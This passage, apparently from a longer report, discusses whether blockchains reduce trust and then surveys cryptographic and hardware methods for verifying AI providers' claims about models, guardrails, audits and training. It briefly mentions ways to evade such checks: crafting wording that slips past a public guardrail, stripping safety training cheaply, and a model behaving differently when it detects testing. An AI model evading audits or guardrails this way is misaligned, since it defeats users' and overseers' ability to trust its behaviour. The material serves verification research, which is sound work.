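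Several people on Arbitrum's forum proposed as a compromise that the council publish in advance when it may act, who may ask it to, and what it must disclose afterwards. Written criteria would make abuse easier to recognise, but the contracts would still carry out anything nine members approved, even if it broke those criteria. L2BEAT's stage 2 standard would enforce a limit in code. Had Arbitrum met it in 2026, the council could not have touched either thief's ether, because the contracts had no error to detect. The council might also have been unable to make the May 2026 repair quickly. Token holders would then have had to fix the flaw through the ordinary process, with its details public for weeks before the fix took effect.

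## Was trust removed, moved or reduced?

Hardly any careful writer now says that "trustless" blockchains removed trust. *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025) argues that blockchains could take over much of the work of governments, yet even it has a section headed "Nothing is 100% trustless". Writers still dispute whether blockchains only moved trust or also reduced it. People can disagree about this even when they agree that nine members of Arbitrum's council can act in the name of any address on the network, and that Bitcoin's developers cannot create an extra coin unless other people's nodes accept it.

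### Schneier's case that trust moved to technology

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks blockchains moved trust, and often to a worse place. Schneier (2019), in *There’s No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Bitcoin does away with some intermediaries, but its users must instead rely on cryptography, protocols, software, computers and a network.
2. Users have to trust these absolutely, because they are often single points of failure.
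3. When one of them fails, the users have no recourse.
4. Most people find a legal system easier to trust than code they cannot audit.
5. Blockchains therefore shift trust without eliminating it, and are often much worse than what they replace.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is too strong for Ethereum, which kept finalising blocks despite the Prysm bug of December 2025. It fits Bitcoin better, since most Bitcoin nodes run the same software. But Bitcoin recovered from its bugs in 2010 and 2013 because people intervened.

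The third premise is false as stated. Investors in The DAO got their ether back, stablecoin issuers froze part of what thieves took from Binance, and Binance promised to cover the rest. In each case the victims depended on people who could override the code or chose to pay. Schneier maintains that every blockchain needs people who can override its rules, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that victims have no recourse. The weaker premise that help is usually at somebody's discretion still holds. Ethereum's users rescued The DAO's investors but not the owners of the wallets frozen by Parity's accident.

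Irreversible payments also create a risk when people exchange them for reversible ones. If Ana sells bitcoin to a stranger who pays by credit card, the stranger can cancel the card payment after the coins arrive. Schneier mentions that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, lost $70,000 in bitcoin by forgetting this difference.

A defender can answer the fourth premise by pointing out that bank customers cannot audit their bank either. They rely on regulators and accountants, much as bitcoin owners rely on programmers who read the code. Schneier's reply draws on his wider theory that morals, reputation, institutions with laws, and security technology make people behave well enough for strangers to trust them. Banks rely on all four. Blockchain enthusiasts try to rely on security technology alone, but people still choose a wallet or an exchange by its reputation. *Blockchain’s Struggle to Deliver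 Impersonal Exchange* (Arruñada, 2017) had similarly predicted that blockchain applications would still need specialist intermediaries and public enforcement, and the exchanges, oracles and court orders of the following years support that prediction.

Schneier concludes that users often end up worse off, but he makes that comparison only for people who have good alternatives. Someone with an insured account at a sound bank gives up a lot by moving her savings to a smart contract, while someone whose government freezes its critics' accounts may give up much less. He dismisses cases like the second by saying that only speculators, criminals and people who dislike government currencies use cryptocurrencies, but offers no data.

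### Confidence in place of trust

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, also think "trustless" is misleading, but they argue that blockchains supply confidence instead. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they treat trust as a decision to rely on somebody who could betray you, made with some awareness of the risk. Confidence is an assured expectation, based on experience or evidence, that a system will behave predictably. A confident person does not stop to consider the risk or the alternatives.

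*How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025) compares hiring a babysitter with using a cash machine. A parent who hires a babysitter judges her character and accepts that the judgement may be wrong. The same parent takes money from a cash machine without thinking about any particular banker. According to the article, a parent let down by the babysitter feels betrayed and blames herself for choosing badly, but if the machine fails, she blames the system.

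Bitcoin produces confidence of this kind. Anyone who understands its rules can predict how many new coins a block will create without knowing who will mine it. But the prediction holds only if mining pools don't collude and developers don't persuade everyone to install bad software. Exchanges, large coin holders and regulators can also change how the system works. De Filippi and her co-authors describe the mining pools' repair of the 2013 split as effectively a 51% attack, though one meant to save the network.

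Confidence in the procedure therefore depends on trust in the people who can change or suspend it. The 2025 article finds the same pattern in the history of the web. Early users could not trust the strangers they met online, so companies such as Facebook built platforms and policed them. Users then found they could not fully trust the companies. Blockchains were supposed to make the companies unnecessary, but users still had to decide whether they could trust the developers and validators.

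### A user who cannot read code

Suppose Carla wants to deposit her savings in a lending contract. Its code is public, and a programmer could work out what it will do, but Carla cannot read it. De Filippi and colleagues think she could still have confidence in it. Airline passengers do not understand aircraft either, but they know that few planes crash, and they rely on engineers and safety rules. Carla could likewise check the contract's record and who audited it.

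Her evidence is much weaker than the passenger's. Airlines have flown millions of flights, while she has the history of only one contract. Nobody is paid for finding a way to make a plane crash, but a thief can profit from robbing a contract and can wait until it holds enough money to be worth the effort. Even if thieves didn't wait, a clean record would show little. If a thousand contracts each had a 45% chance of being robbed each year, about fifty would still be untouched after five years. Truebit's contract lasted almost five years before somebody emptied it.

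Suppose three people hold an upgrade key to the contract. Carla has never heard of upgrade keys. David knows about this one, has looked up the three holders and has decided to rely on them. By the definitions above, Carla has confidence and David has trust. They differ in how much they know, but they depend on the same people, and both lose everything if the three decide to steal. Mt. Gox's customers presumably had confidence too before the exchange stopped withdrawals.

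De Filippi and her co-authors could reply that they set out to describe how people relate to a system, and that Carla's mistake is the one they warn about. In New Public's *The Blockchain Con Men*, an essay for general readers, they write that many users falsely assume blockchains need no trust, and that swindlers exploit this. That explains well why each failure surprises people, but Carla can't use it to judge whether her confidence is justified. For that, she has to ask who could harm her and how many of them would have to cooperate.

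### Trust as something to minimise

Thoughtful defenders of blockchains concede that some trust remains but argue that good design reduces it. Szabo called trusted third parties security holes in 2001. In *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, written when Bitcoin was eight years old, he admits that Bitcoin wastes computing power and processes fewer payments than PayPal or Visa. He argues that this waste makes possible "social scalability", his term for an institution's ability to overcome the limits of human minds and motives that restrict which people, and how many, can take part.

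People can keep track of only about 150 relationships, according to a well-known estimate. Beyond that, they need institutions that make them less vulnerable to one another. Money and markets do this by letting a buyer rely on a stranger's self-interest. Law does it by punishing theft and fraud, but it works best within one country. Szabo thinks a public blockchain can do the same for people who don't share laws, a language or customs, because they can all check the same computation. He calls the aim "trust minimisation" and says that no institution or technology is fully trustless. For example, encryption can keep outsiders from reading an email, but the sender must still trust the recipient not to forward it.

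Szabo's argument about social scalability is a serious answer to Schneier's complaint about the cost of mining, because an expensive system may be worth its price if it lets many more people deal with each other. The evidence for it is weaker. Szabo writes that Bitcoin had run for eight years with almost no financial loss "on the chain itself", which excludes the losses at the Mt. Gox exchange. He also suggests measuring social scalability by how many people can benefit from taking part. Binance alone has hundreds of millions of users, but it is a company that holds their coins, so its size only shows that an intermediary can grow very large.

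In an essay first published in 2020 and reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defines trust as any assumption about how other people will behave. To compare systems, he asks how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, what would motivate them to do so, and how badly the system fails if they don't. The table applies his first two questions to nine parties, each with an independent 5% chance of misbehaving. The percentage is arbitrary, as it was for bridge committees.

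| Buterin's name | The system works if | Example | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | one particular party behaves | KelpDAO's single verifier | 5% |
| N of N | all nine behave | a message that nine relays must pass on | 37% |
| N/2 of N | at least five behave | Bitcoin's miners | 0.003% |
| Few of N | a few behave (here, two) | programmers who look for bugs | 3 in 10 billion |
| 1 of N | at least one behaves | observers who can each disprove a false report | 2 in a trillion |
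| 0 of N | nobody else needs to behave | Ben's node checking a block | none |

Such numbers are misleading when the parties share an employer or a web page, as Ronin's validators and Bybit's signers did. Buterin's third question includes whether the parties need to be uncoordinated, but no formula can determine this.

He also argues that "1 of N" is much closer to needing nobody than to "1 of 1", because a user whose provider disappears or turns dishonest can switch to another. Switching works well when a provider disappears, since the user notices at once, but a provider that lies about a payment may harm her before she has any reason to switch.

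Ludlow, writing as EJ Spode, raised a further objection in Blockcast's *Explore the Vitalki Buterin trust model*, a translated reply to Buterin. He thought users must also trust that a system is in a reliable state, and that this trust is more dangerous because it is harder to see. The KelpDAO theft illustrates his point, because the altered nodes sent LayerZero's monitoring tools correct data throughout. Buterin accepts a version of the objection. Even the software that checks a block depends on the few people who look for its bugs, so he compares perfecting some other part of an application to fitting a steel door while the windows are open.

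Trust is also hard to treat as a quantity because Buterin's four questions do not add up to one number. A bank is a single party, but insurance may limit its customers' losses. Stealing through Arbitrum's council takes nine people, though users might recover nothing. Neither arrangement requires less trust in every respect, so the overall comparison depends on how much weight a user gives each question. A design clearly reduces trust only when it does better on at least one question and no worse on the others. Ben's full node meets that standard when compared with a light wallet, because he no longer has to assume that miners reject invalid payments and gives up only some disk space and effort.

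### Whether checking and leaving restrain insiders

In November 2025 Buterin, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner, all members of the Ethereum Foundation (Devcon, *Fireside Chat*, 2025), turned the defence into a set of rules, the Trustless Manifesto. It sets three rules for a protocol: no step may depend on a secret held by a single party other than the user, no intermediary may be irreplaceable, and anyone must be able to check every result from public data. KelpDAO's bridge broke at least the third rule, because nobody could tell from Ethereum's data whether a transfer on the other chain had happened.

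The manifesto states aims, so it doesn't show whether existing systems meet them. It depends on the argument that users' ability to check or leave should restrain insiders even if few users ever do either, which can be tested against the record. A few checkers can be enough when anyone can confirm what they find, as when customers check an exchange's proof of reserves.

Whether the prospect of being caught deters an insider depends on what he can keep. Suppose he could steal G, and exposure, which has a probability d, would cost him a position worth L. If he keeps the money either way, stealing pays whenever

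G > d × L

An insider who could steal $100 million and has $20 million to lose would profit even if exposure were certain. As with Budish's limit on mining, the deterrent has to grow with the amount that could be stolen. Checks work much better when they come before the money moves. Miners who award themselves extra coins gain nothing, because other nodes automatically reject the block. A timelock gives Ana a similar advantage if she, or someone who warns her, reads the new code before it takes effect. When an emergency council acts, she can study what it did only afterwards.

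The option to leave restrains insiders only if enough people would use it and have somewhere to go. The opponents of Bitcoin Core's new data policy could leave in August 2026, but almost nobody followed them. Most of Binance's customers stayed after the theft. They may have reasonably trusted its promise to pay, but because they stayed, the company faced much less pressure than their right to leave would lead one to expect.

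### What the losses show

If trust moved, thefts should show where it went. TRM Labs found that attacks on infrastructure accounted for more than 80% of the roughly $2.1 billion stolen in the first half of 2025. These attacks include stealing keys and altering web pages, and they often begin with deceiving an employee. In the first half of 2026, compromises of people and infrastructure accounted for about 76% of the money stolen but only 15% of the incidents. The average theft of this kind was therefore about 18 times as large as the average of the others, most of which exploited flaws in code.

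A few thefts dominate these percentages. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion of the 2025 total, and without that theft the share of infrastructure attacks could be as low as 30%. For the first half of 2026, the security firm Blockaid counted 212 incidents and more than $1.1 billion in losses. If TRM's total was similar, leaving out Drift and KelpDAO would reduce the share from 76% to about half. The theft from Binance that October was more than five times as large as all the losses Blockaid had counted for those six months.

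Incident counts are even less reliable than totals of money stolen, because each firm decides what counts as an incident. For the first half of 2025, TRM counted 75 incidents and CertiK counted 344. CertiK's count included 132 cases of phishing, in which a thief tricks people into giving access to their wallets. The two firms' totals of money stolen were much closer, at $2.1 billion and $2.5 billion, because any firm would count a billion-dollar theft. Chainalysis, which also tracks small thefts from individuals, counted 158,000 of them in 2025, worth about $713 million. All these firms sell protection, audits or tracing, so they gain when the danger looks large, and they can choose categories that suit what they sell.

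The many small thefts through flawed code support Schneier's argument. Their victims relied on programs that few of them could read, and most had no council or issuer to rescue them. The few very large thefts fit the confidence thesis, because they exploited people and machines that users rarely thought about. But Buterin could also cite most of these large thefts as evidence for his view. KelpDAO's bridge relied on one verifier, Binance's withdrawals relied on one signing system, and Bybit's signers all relied on one web page. These are "1 of 1" arrangements, though some looked like committees, and he would advise getting rid of them.

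The answer therefore depends largely on what counts as part of the system. A defender would say the Binance theft is not evidence against blockchains, since Binance's customers had chosen to trust a company. Schneier insists on judging the technology together with the people and businesses around it, because most users reach it through them. Both positions are consistent. The defender's is right for deciding whether cryptographic checks work, and Schneier's for deciding whether ordinary users are safer.

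Digital signatures and Bitcoin's supply rule have held up well, which is the best evidence that trust was reduced. Users rely on far fewer people to authorize payments and limit the money supply than bank customers do.

### What the losses leave out

Total losses are also a poor measure of risk unless one knows how much money was exposed. Suppose lending contracts hold $100 billion and lose $500 million in a year, while bridges hold $20 billion and lose $300 million. The contracts lost more, but a dollar in a bridge was three times as likely to be lost. A fair test of trust minimisation would compare these rates for systems that do similar work but differ in how many people could steal from them. Dollar totals also depend on coin prices, so a theft of the same number of coins counts as twice the loss after the price doubles.

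The figures usually record what a thief took, whoever bore the loss in the end. They leave out most lost keys and people whose honest payments an issuer blocked. They also cannot include benefits such as thefts that never happened because a node would have rejected them, or savings that someone kept because no bank could freeze them. The estimate in *Legitimate Overrides* covers only losses that people prevented by overriding the code. Nobody can observe how much an insider would have stolen if the public had been unable to check.

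## What cryptography can prove about an AI system

Suppose Ana pays a company for a chatbot. The company tells her which model writes the answers, that it trained the model only on licensed text, and that a safety filter checks every reply. Ana sees only the text on her screen. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list several things such a company could do without a customer noticing. It could answer with a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises, leave out some of the data a customer paid it to train on, or skip a promised privacy step.

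A provider may have an innocent reason to switch models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that large models are expensive to run, so a provider might switch to a cheaper one when demand is high. A provider might also prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and removing the safety training from an openly available 70-billion-parameter model can cost less than $200. A company could also deliberately show auditors a fair model and give its users a biased one.

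Ben's node checked a bitcoin payment by repeating the whole calculation, which was easy because it had a copy of the ledger. Ana can't do the same with the company's model because the company keeps it secret, and even if the company published it, her laptop probably couldn't run it. She needs evidence that takes much less computation to check than the original calculation, and the company will want it to reveal as little of the model as possible.

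### A fingerprint of the model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which its developer adjusts during training. The developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash of the file that contains the weights, and cannot later pass off a different model as that one. If the developer uses a Merkle tree, it can also reveal a few weights and prove that they belong to the committed model.

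A plain hash takes little computation and relies only on the security of the hash function. Commitments designed for zero-knowledge proofs take more computation. Xia and colleagues cite times of 156 to 554 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but a developer can reuse the commitment as long as the weights stay the same.

Everyone also has to see the same commitment, because otherwise the company could give one hash to an auditor and another to Ana. A public log prevents this. Ana still can't tell from the commitment which model answered her, since the company could commit to one model and run another.

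### Proving every step of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the model the company committed to. The company runs the model on Ana's question and sends her the answer with a short proof. Ana can then check the proof on her computer without learning the model's secret weights.

To make this possible, the company rewrites the model's calculation as equations in whole numbers. Most of a language model's calculation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called the sumcheck protocol lets Ana verify such a sum without adding up the terms. Suppose the company has committed to a table with 3 and 5 in row 0, and 2 and 4 in row 1. The formula 3 − x + 2y gives the entry in row x and column y. The four entries add up to 14, but the company claims they add up to 15.

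1. Ana asks for a formula for the total of row x. The true one is 8 − 2x, which gives 8 and 6. These add up to 14, so the company has to send a false formula, such as 8 − x, which gives 8 and 7.
2. Ana picks a random number for x, say 10, even though the table has no row 10. The false formula gives −2 and the true one gives −12, so the company now has to defend −2.
3. She asks for a formula for the entries in row 10. The true one is −7 + 2y, whose values in columns 0 and 1 add up to −12. The company sends −2 + 2y instead, whose values add up to −2.
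4. Ana picks a random number for y, say 4. The company's formula gives 6. When it opens its commitment at that point, the value is 1, and Ana rejects the claim.

The company's lie goes undetected only if Ana happens to pick a number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and real systems pick from an enormous range of numbers, so the chance is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For operations other than sums and products, the company proves that each input-result pair appears in an agreed table.

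Ana's side of this is cheap, usually taking between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. The company's side is not. Language models read and write text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, which are also called tokens but have nothing to do with tokens on a blockchain. Xia and colleagues collected these reported speeds:

| Model | What the proof covers | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | A whole generated text | 174 tokens a minute |
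| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | A whole generated text | 86 tokens a minute |
| A model with 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Just under 15 minutes |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | Generated text | 53 tokens a second |

The figures come from different machines and proof methods, so they can't be used as a ranking. Even for one model, the proving time varies a good deal. Using zkLLM, a well-known proving program, Anchuri and colleagues took 388 seconds (about 6.5 minutes) to produce a proof for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Xia and colleagues timed one of that model's 32 layers on other hardware with a modified version of the program, and estimated that the whole model would take about 25 minutes.

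The speed in the last row would be fast enough for an ordinary conversation. It comes from a blog post by Attestable, the company that built the prover, and has not been peer reviewed. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, nobody outside the company could rerun the test as of 12 August 2026. Attestable also had not said which proof system it used, so reviewers could not assess the system's security. The claim may be true, but it is too early to rely on it.

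### Where the cost comes from

AI chips get their speed from rough arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Proofs need exact arithmetic, often on numbers of about 256 bits, and the prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one training step on a model with 7 billion weights, a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It could run on a single graphics chip only because it handled the layers one at a time.

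Xia and colleagues measured six proving programs and found no single operation that explains why they are slow. In a program that proves training steps, opening commitments took 47% of the time for inputs of 64 tokens but 26% for inputs of 2,048. The time spent on the fixed weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds, while the time spent on intermediate values grew from about 6 seconds to 55. They also made four changes to zkLLM that should have sped it up. Some did, but others slowed it down, and the total time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

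Unlike attestation, these proofs do not require Ana to trust a chip maker. She relies on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have studied for years. She also relies on the software to check what she thinks it checks, which is less certain. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. They describe this as a limitation of that code, not of the method. The omission resembles the one in Verus's bridge, whose programmers left out a comparison.

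A complete proof can also mislead. A company could choose the weights of a large model so that its calculation reduces to that of a much smaller one. The commitment would match, the model would have the advertised number of weights, and every proof would be valid, but Ana would get a small model's answers.

### Checking one random path

Ana may not need to check every step if the company cannot predict which ones she will check. Anchuri and colleagues built a method on this idea:

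1. The server runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values as well as the answer.
2. Ana picks one of the output values at random. The server reveals it, the earlier values that went into it and the weights involved, and proves that they match the commitments.
3. Her computer redoes that one calculation. It then picks one of the earlier values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches her question.

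Checking a single random value would be simpler, but it would often miss a substitution, because similar models differ mainly in their later layers. On the same machine and the same Llama 2 model, the method compared with a full proof as follows:

| | Full proof | One random path |
|---|---|---|
| Server's work | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Ana's work | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Size of the evidence | 183 kilobytes | 3.4 megabytes |

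The server's work falls by a factor of more than 60,000, but the guarantee is weaker. It relies on the observation that models with noticeably different answers also have different intermediate values. In tests, the method distinguished Llama 2's chat version from its base model, and when the researchers tried to forge the intermediate values, none of about 3.5 million sampled paths came close to passing. But nobody has proved that the pattern always holds, and a cleverer forgery method might do better.

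A cheat who can confine the changes to a single value is especially hard to catch. If the widest layer has N values, one random path may have only a 1/N chance of passing through the altered one. At those odds, with N at 4,096, the formula for exchange customers who check their balances gives Ana a 22% chance of catching the cheat at least once in 1,000 answers. She needs about 12,300 answers to reach 95%. The method therefore suits an auditor who can check many answers from a provider with a lot to lose better than a patient who wants to be sure about one diagnosis. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which a company with a secret model may refuse to do. Ana also has to take part herself, because she must make her choices after the server has committed.

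### Two providers and a referee

Ana could instead send her question to two providers that run the same model, and accept the answer if they agree. If they disagree, they compare commitments to their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving until they find the first step on which they differ, and a referee redoes only that step. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons. Arbitrum settles disputes about its ledger in a similar way.

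This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model once, far less than a full proof. Ana has to assume that at least one provider is honest. That is a mild assumption if the providers are rivals, but a developer with a secret model would have to give a rival the weights. Running the model on two of the developer's own servers would add little protection because the developer would control both, just as Sky Mavis held four of the keys to Ronin's bridge.

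Honest providers can also get different results, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and this can change a model's answer. Designers therefore need software that makes every machine produce exactly the same result.

### Attestation by a protected chip

A trusted execution environment avoids the cost of proving each step. The chip loads a program into an isolated area, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the program's operator cannot extract. This signed statement is the attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the three checks that a user makes:

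1. The signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The hash matches that of the program the user expects.
3. The statement includes a random number that the user has just sent, so it is not an old one.

The program can add hashes of the question and the answer, which ties the statement to one exchange. Bicakci's example is a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it, but an applicant who appeals deserves evidence that the agency used the approved model and guide on the proposal as submitted. A signed record of the hashes would provide that evidence, but it would not show whether the score was fair. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

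Blockchain companies already depend on this hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of nearly half of Ethereum's blocks use it. The paper also notes that the oracle problem remains when a program running on this hardware takes its data from a website.

### Proof-of-guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to test the third claim in Ana's example, that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks every reply. They worked with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and can call on other software. A developer might advertise a guardrail but skip it to save money, and users could not tell.

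In one design, a public program containing the guardrail runs in a trusted execution environment. The developer then loads a private agent, whose inputs, outputs and requests to other software must all pass through the public program. For each reply, the chip signs a statement containing a hash of the public program and a hash of the reply. A user who has the public code can confirm that this guardrail ran, without seeing how the agent works.

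The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a protected part of an Amazon server. They tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims. They then changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the user's checks caught every change. They did not attack the chip. The results confirm that the software works as designed, but this was not a hard test, because any change to hashed or signed data makes the check fail.

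The protected environment made everything somewhat slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Agent's reply, same questions | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Agent's reply, same questions | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, mainly because the whole guardrail program has to fit in the protected memory. For an agent that runs all month, that is roughly $140 instead of $8.

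The guardrails were much less reliable than the attestation. Llama Guard found only 54% of the unsafe cases, so about 46% would pass with a valid attestation. It also flagged 11% of the safe ones. Loki missed 19% of false answers and wrongly rejected 39% of true ones. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as a proof of safety. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail, find wording that gets past it, and have the agent use that wording. A flaw in the public program might also let the agent bypass the guardrail.

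The experiment's guarantee had two further limits. Llama Guard and the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on other companies' servers, outside the protected area. The attestation showed that the program was written to send them requests, but users had to trust those companies to run the right models. In the version for the messaging service Telegram, the signed statement also left out the user's question, so it showed that the guardrail had passed the reply but not what the reply was answering.

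### Attested audits

A filter that runs on every reply is one kind of safeguard. Another is to test the model before people use it, and here the danger is that the company tests one model and serves another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to connect the two:

1. If the model is too big for the protected environment, the company makes a compressed version inside it. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
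2. The auditor loads the test and the company loads the model, both encrypted. The environment runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. A public log stores the statement.
3. When Ana asks a question, the model runs in a protected environment that first confirms its hash against the log. She gets her answer with a statement that links it to the model and its score.

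The company never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, because the protected environment Schnabl and colleagues chose had no graphics chips. It produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. With protection, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but by their prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without protection. They expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

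Compression is a weak point because it can change how a model performs. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% of the answers right and the full one 58.9%. If a company audits the compressed model and serves the full one, the linked hashes show where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. A model might also perform differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the attestation would still record the misleading score.

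### How the company trained the model

Ana's remaining question is about training. Developers can already prove some training steps in zero knowledge, but only for fine-tuning, in which they adapt an existing model with a little extra training. The most practical systems leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Xia and colleagues cite 122 to 249 seconds to prove one such step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. At 249 seconds per proof, a run of 1,000 steps would take about four minutes to carry out and nearly three days to prove.

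A proof that covers only the result takes less computation. It shows that the committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose, and the amount of computation does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations take about 131 seconds to prove. The proof does not show what data the company used.

The alternative is to replay part of the training. The developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and commits to them. An auditor later picks a stretch between two checkpoints, reruns it and compares the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a secret model on their data. AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and the company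 commits to the values at the edges of each block. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment on the company's side replays them, so the weights stay secret.

AFTUNE made training 11% to 36% slower on two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. For the larger model, it also had to store at least 179 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would require about 87 terabytes.

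The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the company has tampered with and what share of the blocks the customer checks. For the smaller model, the same formula as for random paths gives these results:

| What the company did | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
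| Corrupted a tenth of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Corrupted a tenth of the training data | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
| Altered a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

Sampling catches lazy providers easily because skipped work affects many blocks. It catches a saboteur who alters one block only if the customer happens to choose that block. A customer worried about sabotage can replay every block, but this takes more computation.

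The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences, since the replay runs on a different processor. When the researchers checked a model's answers in a common 16-bit number format, these differences were large enough to hide deliberate changes that altered the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the researchers could detect such changes.

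AFTUNE works because the customer supplies the data and both sides agree on the starting model. A developer that trains a new model on its own data could commit to that data and let an auditor replay samples, but the auditor would still need another way to find out whether the data were licensed.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Proof-of-guardrail, attested audits and AFTUNE all assume that the protected chip is secure. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can often defeat this protection with cheap equipment. They placed a small device between the processor and its memory to observe or redirect the encrypted data passing through. In some attacks, they recovered the keys that the chips use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran in a protected environment, and Ana's checks would accept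 it.

The main chip makers replied that their products are not meant to withstand attackers with this kind of physical access, and that customers should rely on the data centre's security. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mostly fears hackers. It helps Ana much less, because the party she wants to check may own the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues say their design should resist attackers with physical access, which is more than the chip makers promise. AFTUNE's threat model excludes attacks on the hardware.

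Attestation is therefore more useful when the company under scrutiny does not run the hardware. In the proof-of-guardrail experiment, Amazon designed the protected environment and operated the server, so a dishonest agent developer could not have tampered with the chip, but users had to trust Amazon instead.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. If a user insists on three attestations, an attacker has to break all three systems to forge a result, as with a bridge that needs three of three signatures. But the weights and test questions are then on three machines, and a leak from any one of the machines exposes them. A developer that keeps all three machines in its own data centre can also open all three.

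## What the blockchain record implies for trust in AI developers

Some people who have built blockchain systems hope to extend "don't trust, verify" from banks to AI developers, using cryptography to check what the companies tell the public. A developer would send a regulator a zero-knowledge proof that its model meets safety standards. The regulator would check the proof without seeing the model, so the developer would keep its secrets and nobody would have to rely on its honesty.

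Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (2016) between the theft from The DAO and the fork that reversed it. He argued that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers share the problem of governing a complicated, clever system with a simple rule that is hard to change later. The DAO's code allowed withdrawals that its programmers never intended, and an AI system told to cure cancer might kill everyone as the most reliable method. Buterin thought it impossible to prove "honesty" in general, but expected partial guarantees to reduce the risk.

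Allen and colleagues describe the gap more exactly. Suppose a driver wants her car to stop at stop signs, so a programmer writes a program that takes pictures from a camera and outputs an instruction to stop or continue. A proof can show that the instruction came from running this program on these pictures, but not that the program does what the driver wanted.

### Five claims and their precedents

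An AI developer might make five kinds of claim, and each has a counterpart in the blockchain record:

| The developer's claim | Similar check on a blockchain | A case the check did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| This model gave this answer | A digital signature | Bybit's signers approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented |
| We followed this procedure | A full node applying the rules | Verus's bridge had no rule that compared the payout with the deposit |
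| This test shows that the model is safe | An oracle's report | Mango's oracle correctly quoted a price that a trader had distorted |
| We have no undisclosed models or training runs | Proof of reserves | An exchange can hide a loan |
| We will keep our commitments | A smart contract's code | Arbitrum's council can replace the code |

### Which model answered, and what the company did

A company that has cryptographically committed to a model can prove, with extra computation, that this model produced a given answer. The proof doesn't show that the answer is true, just as a signature doesn't show that the signer understood the message.

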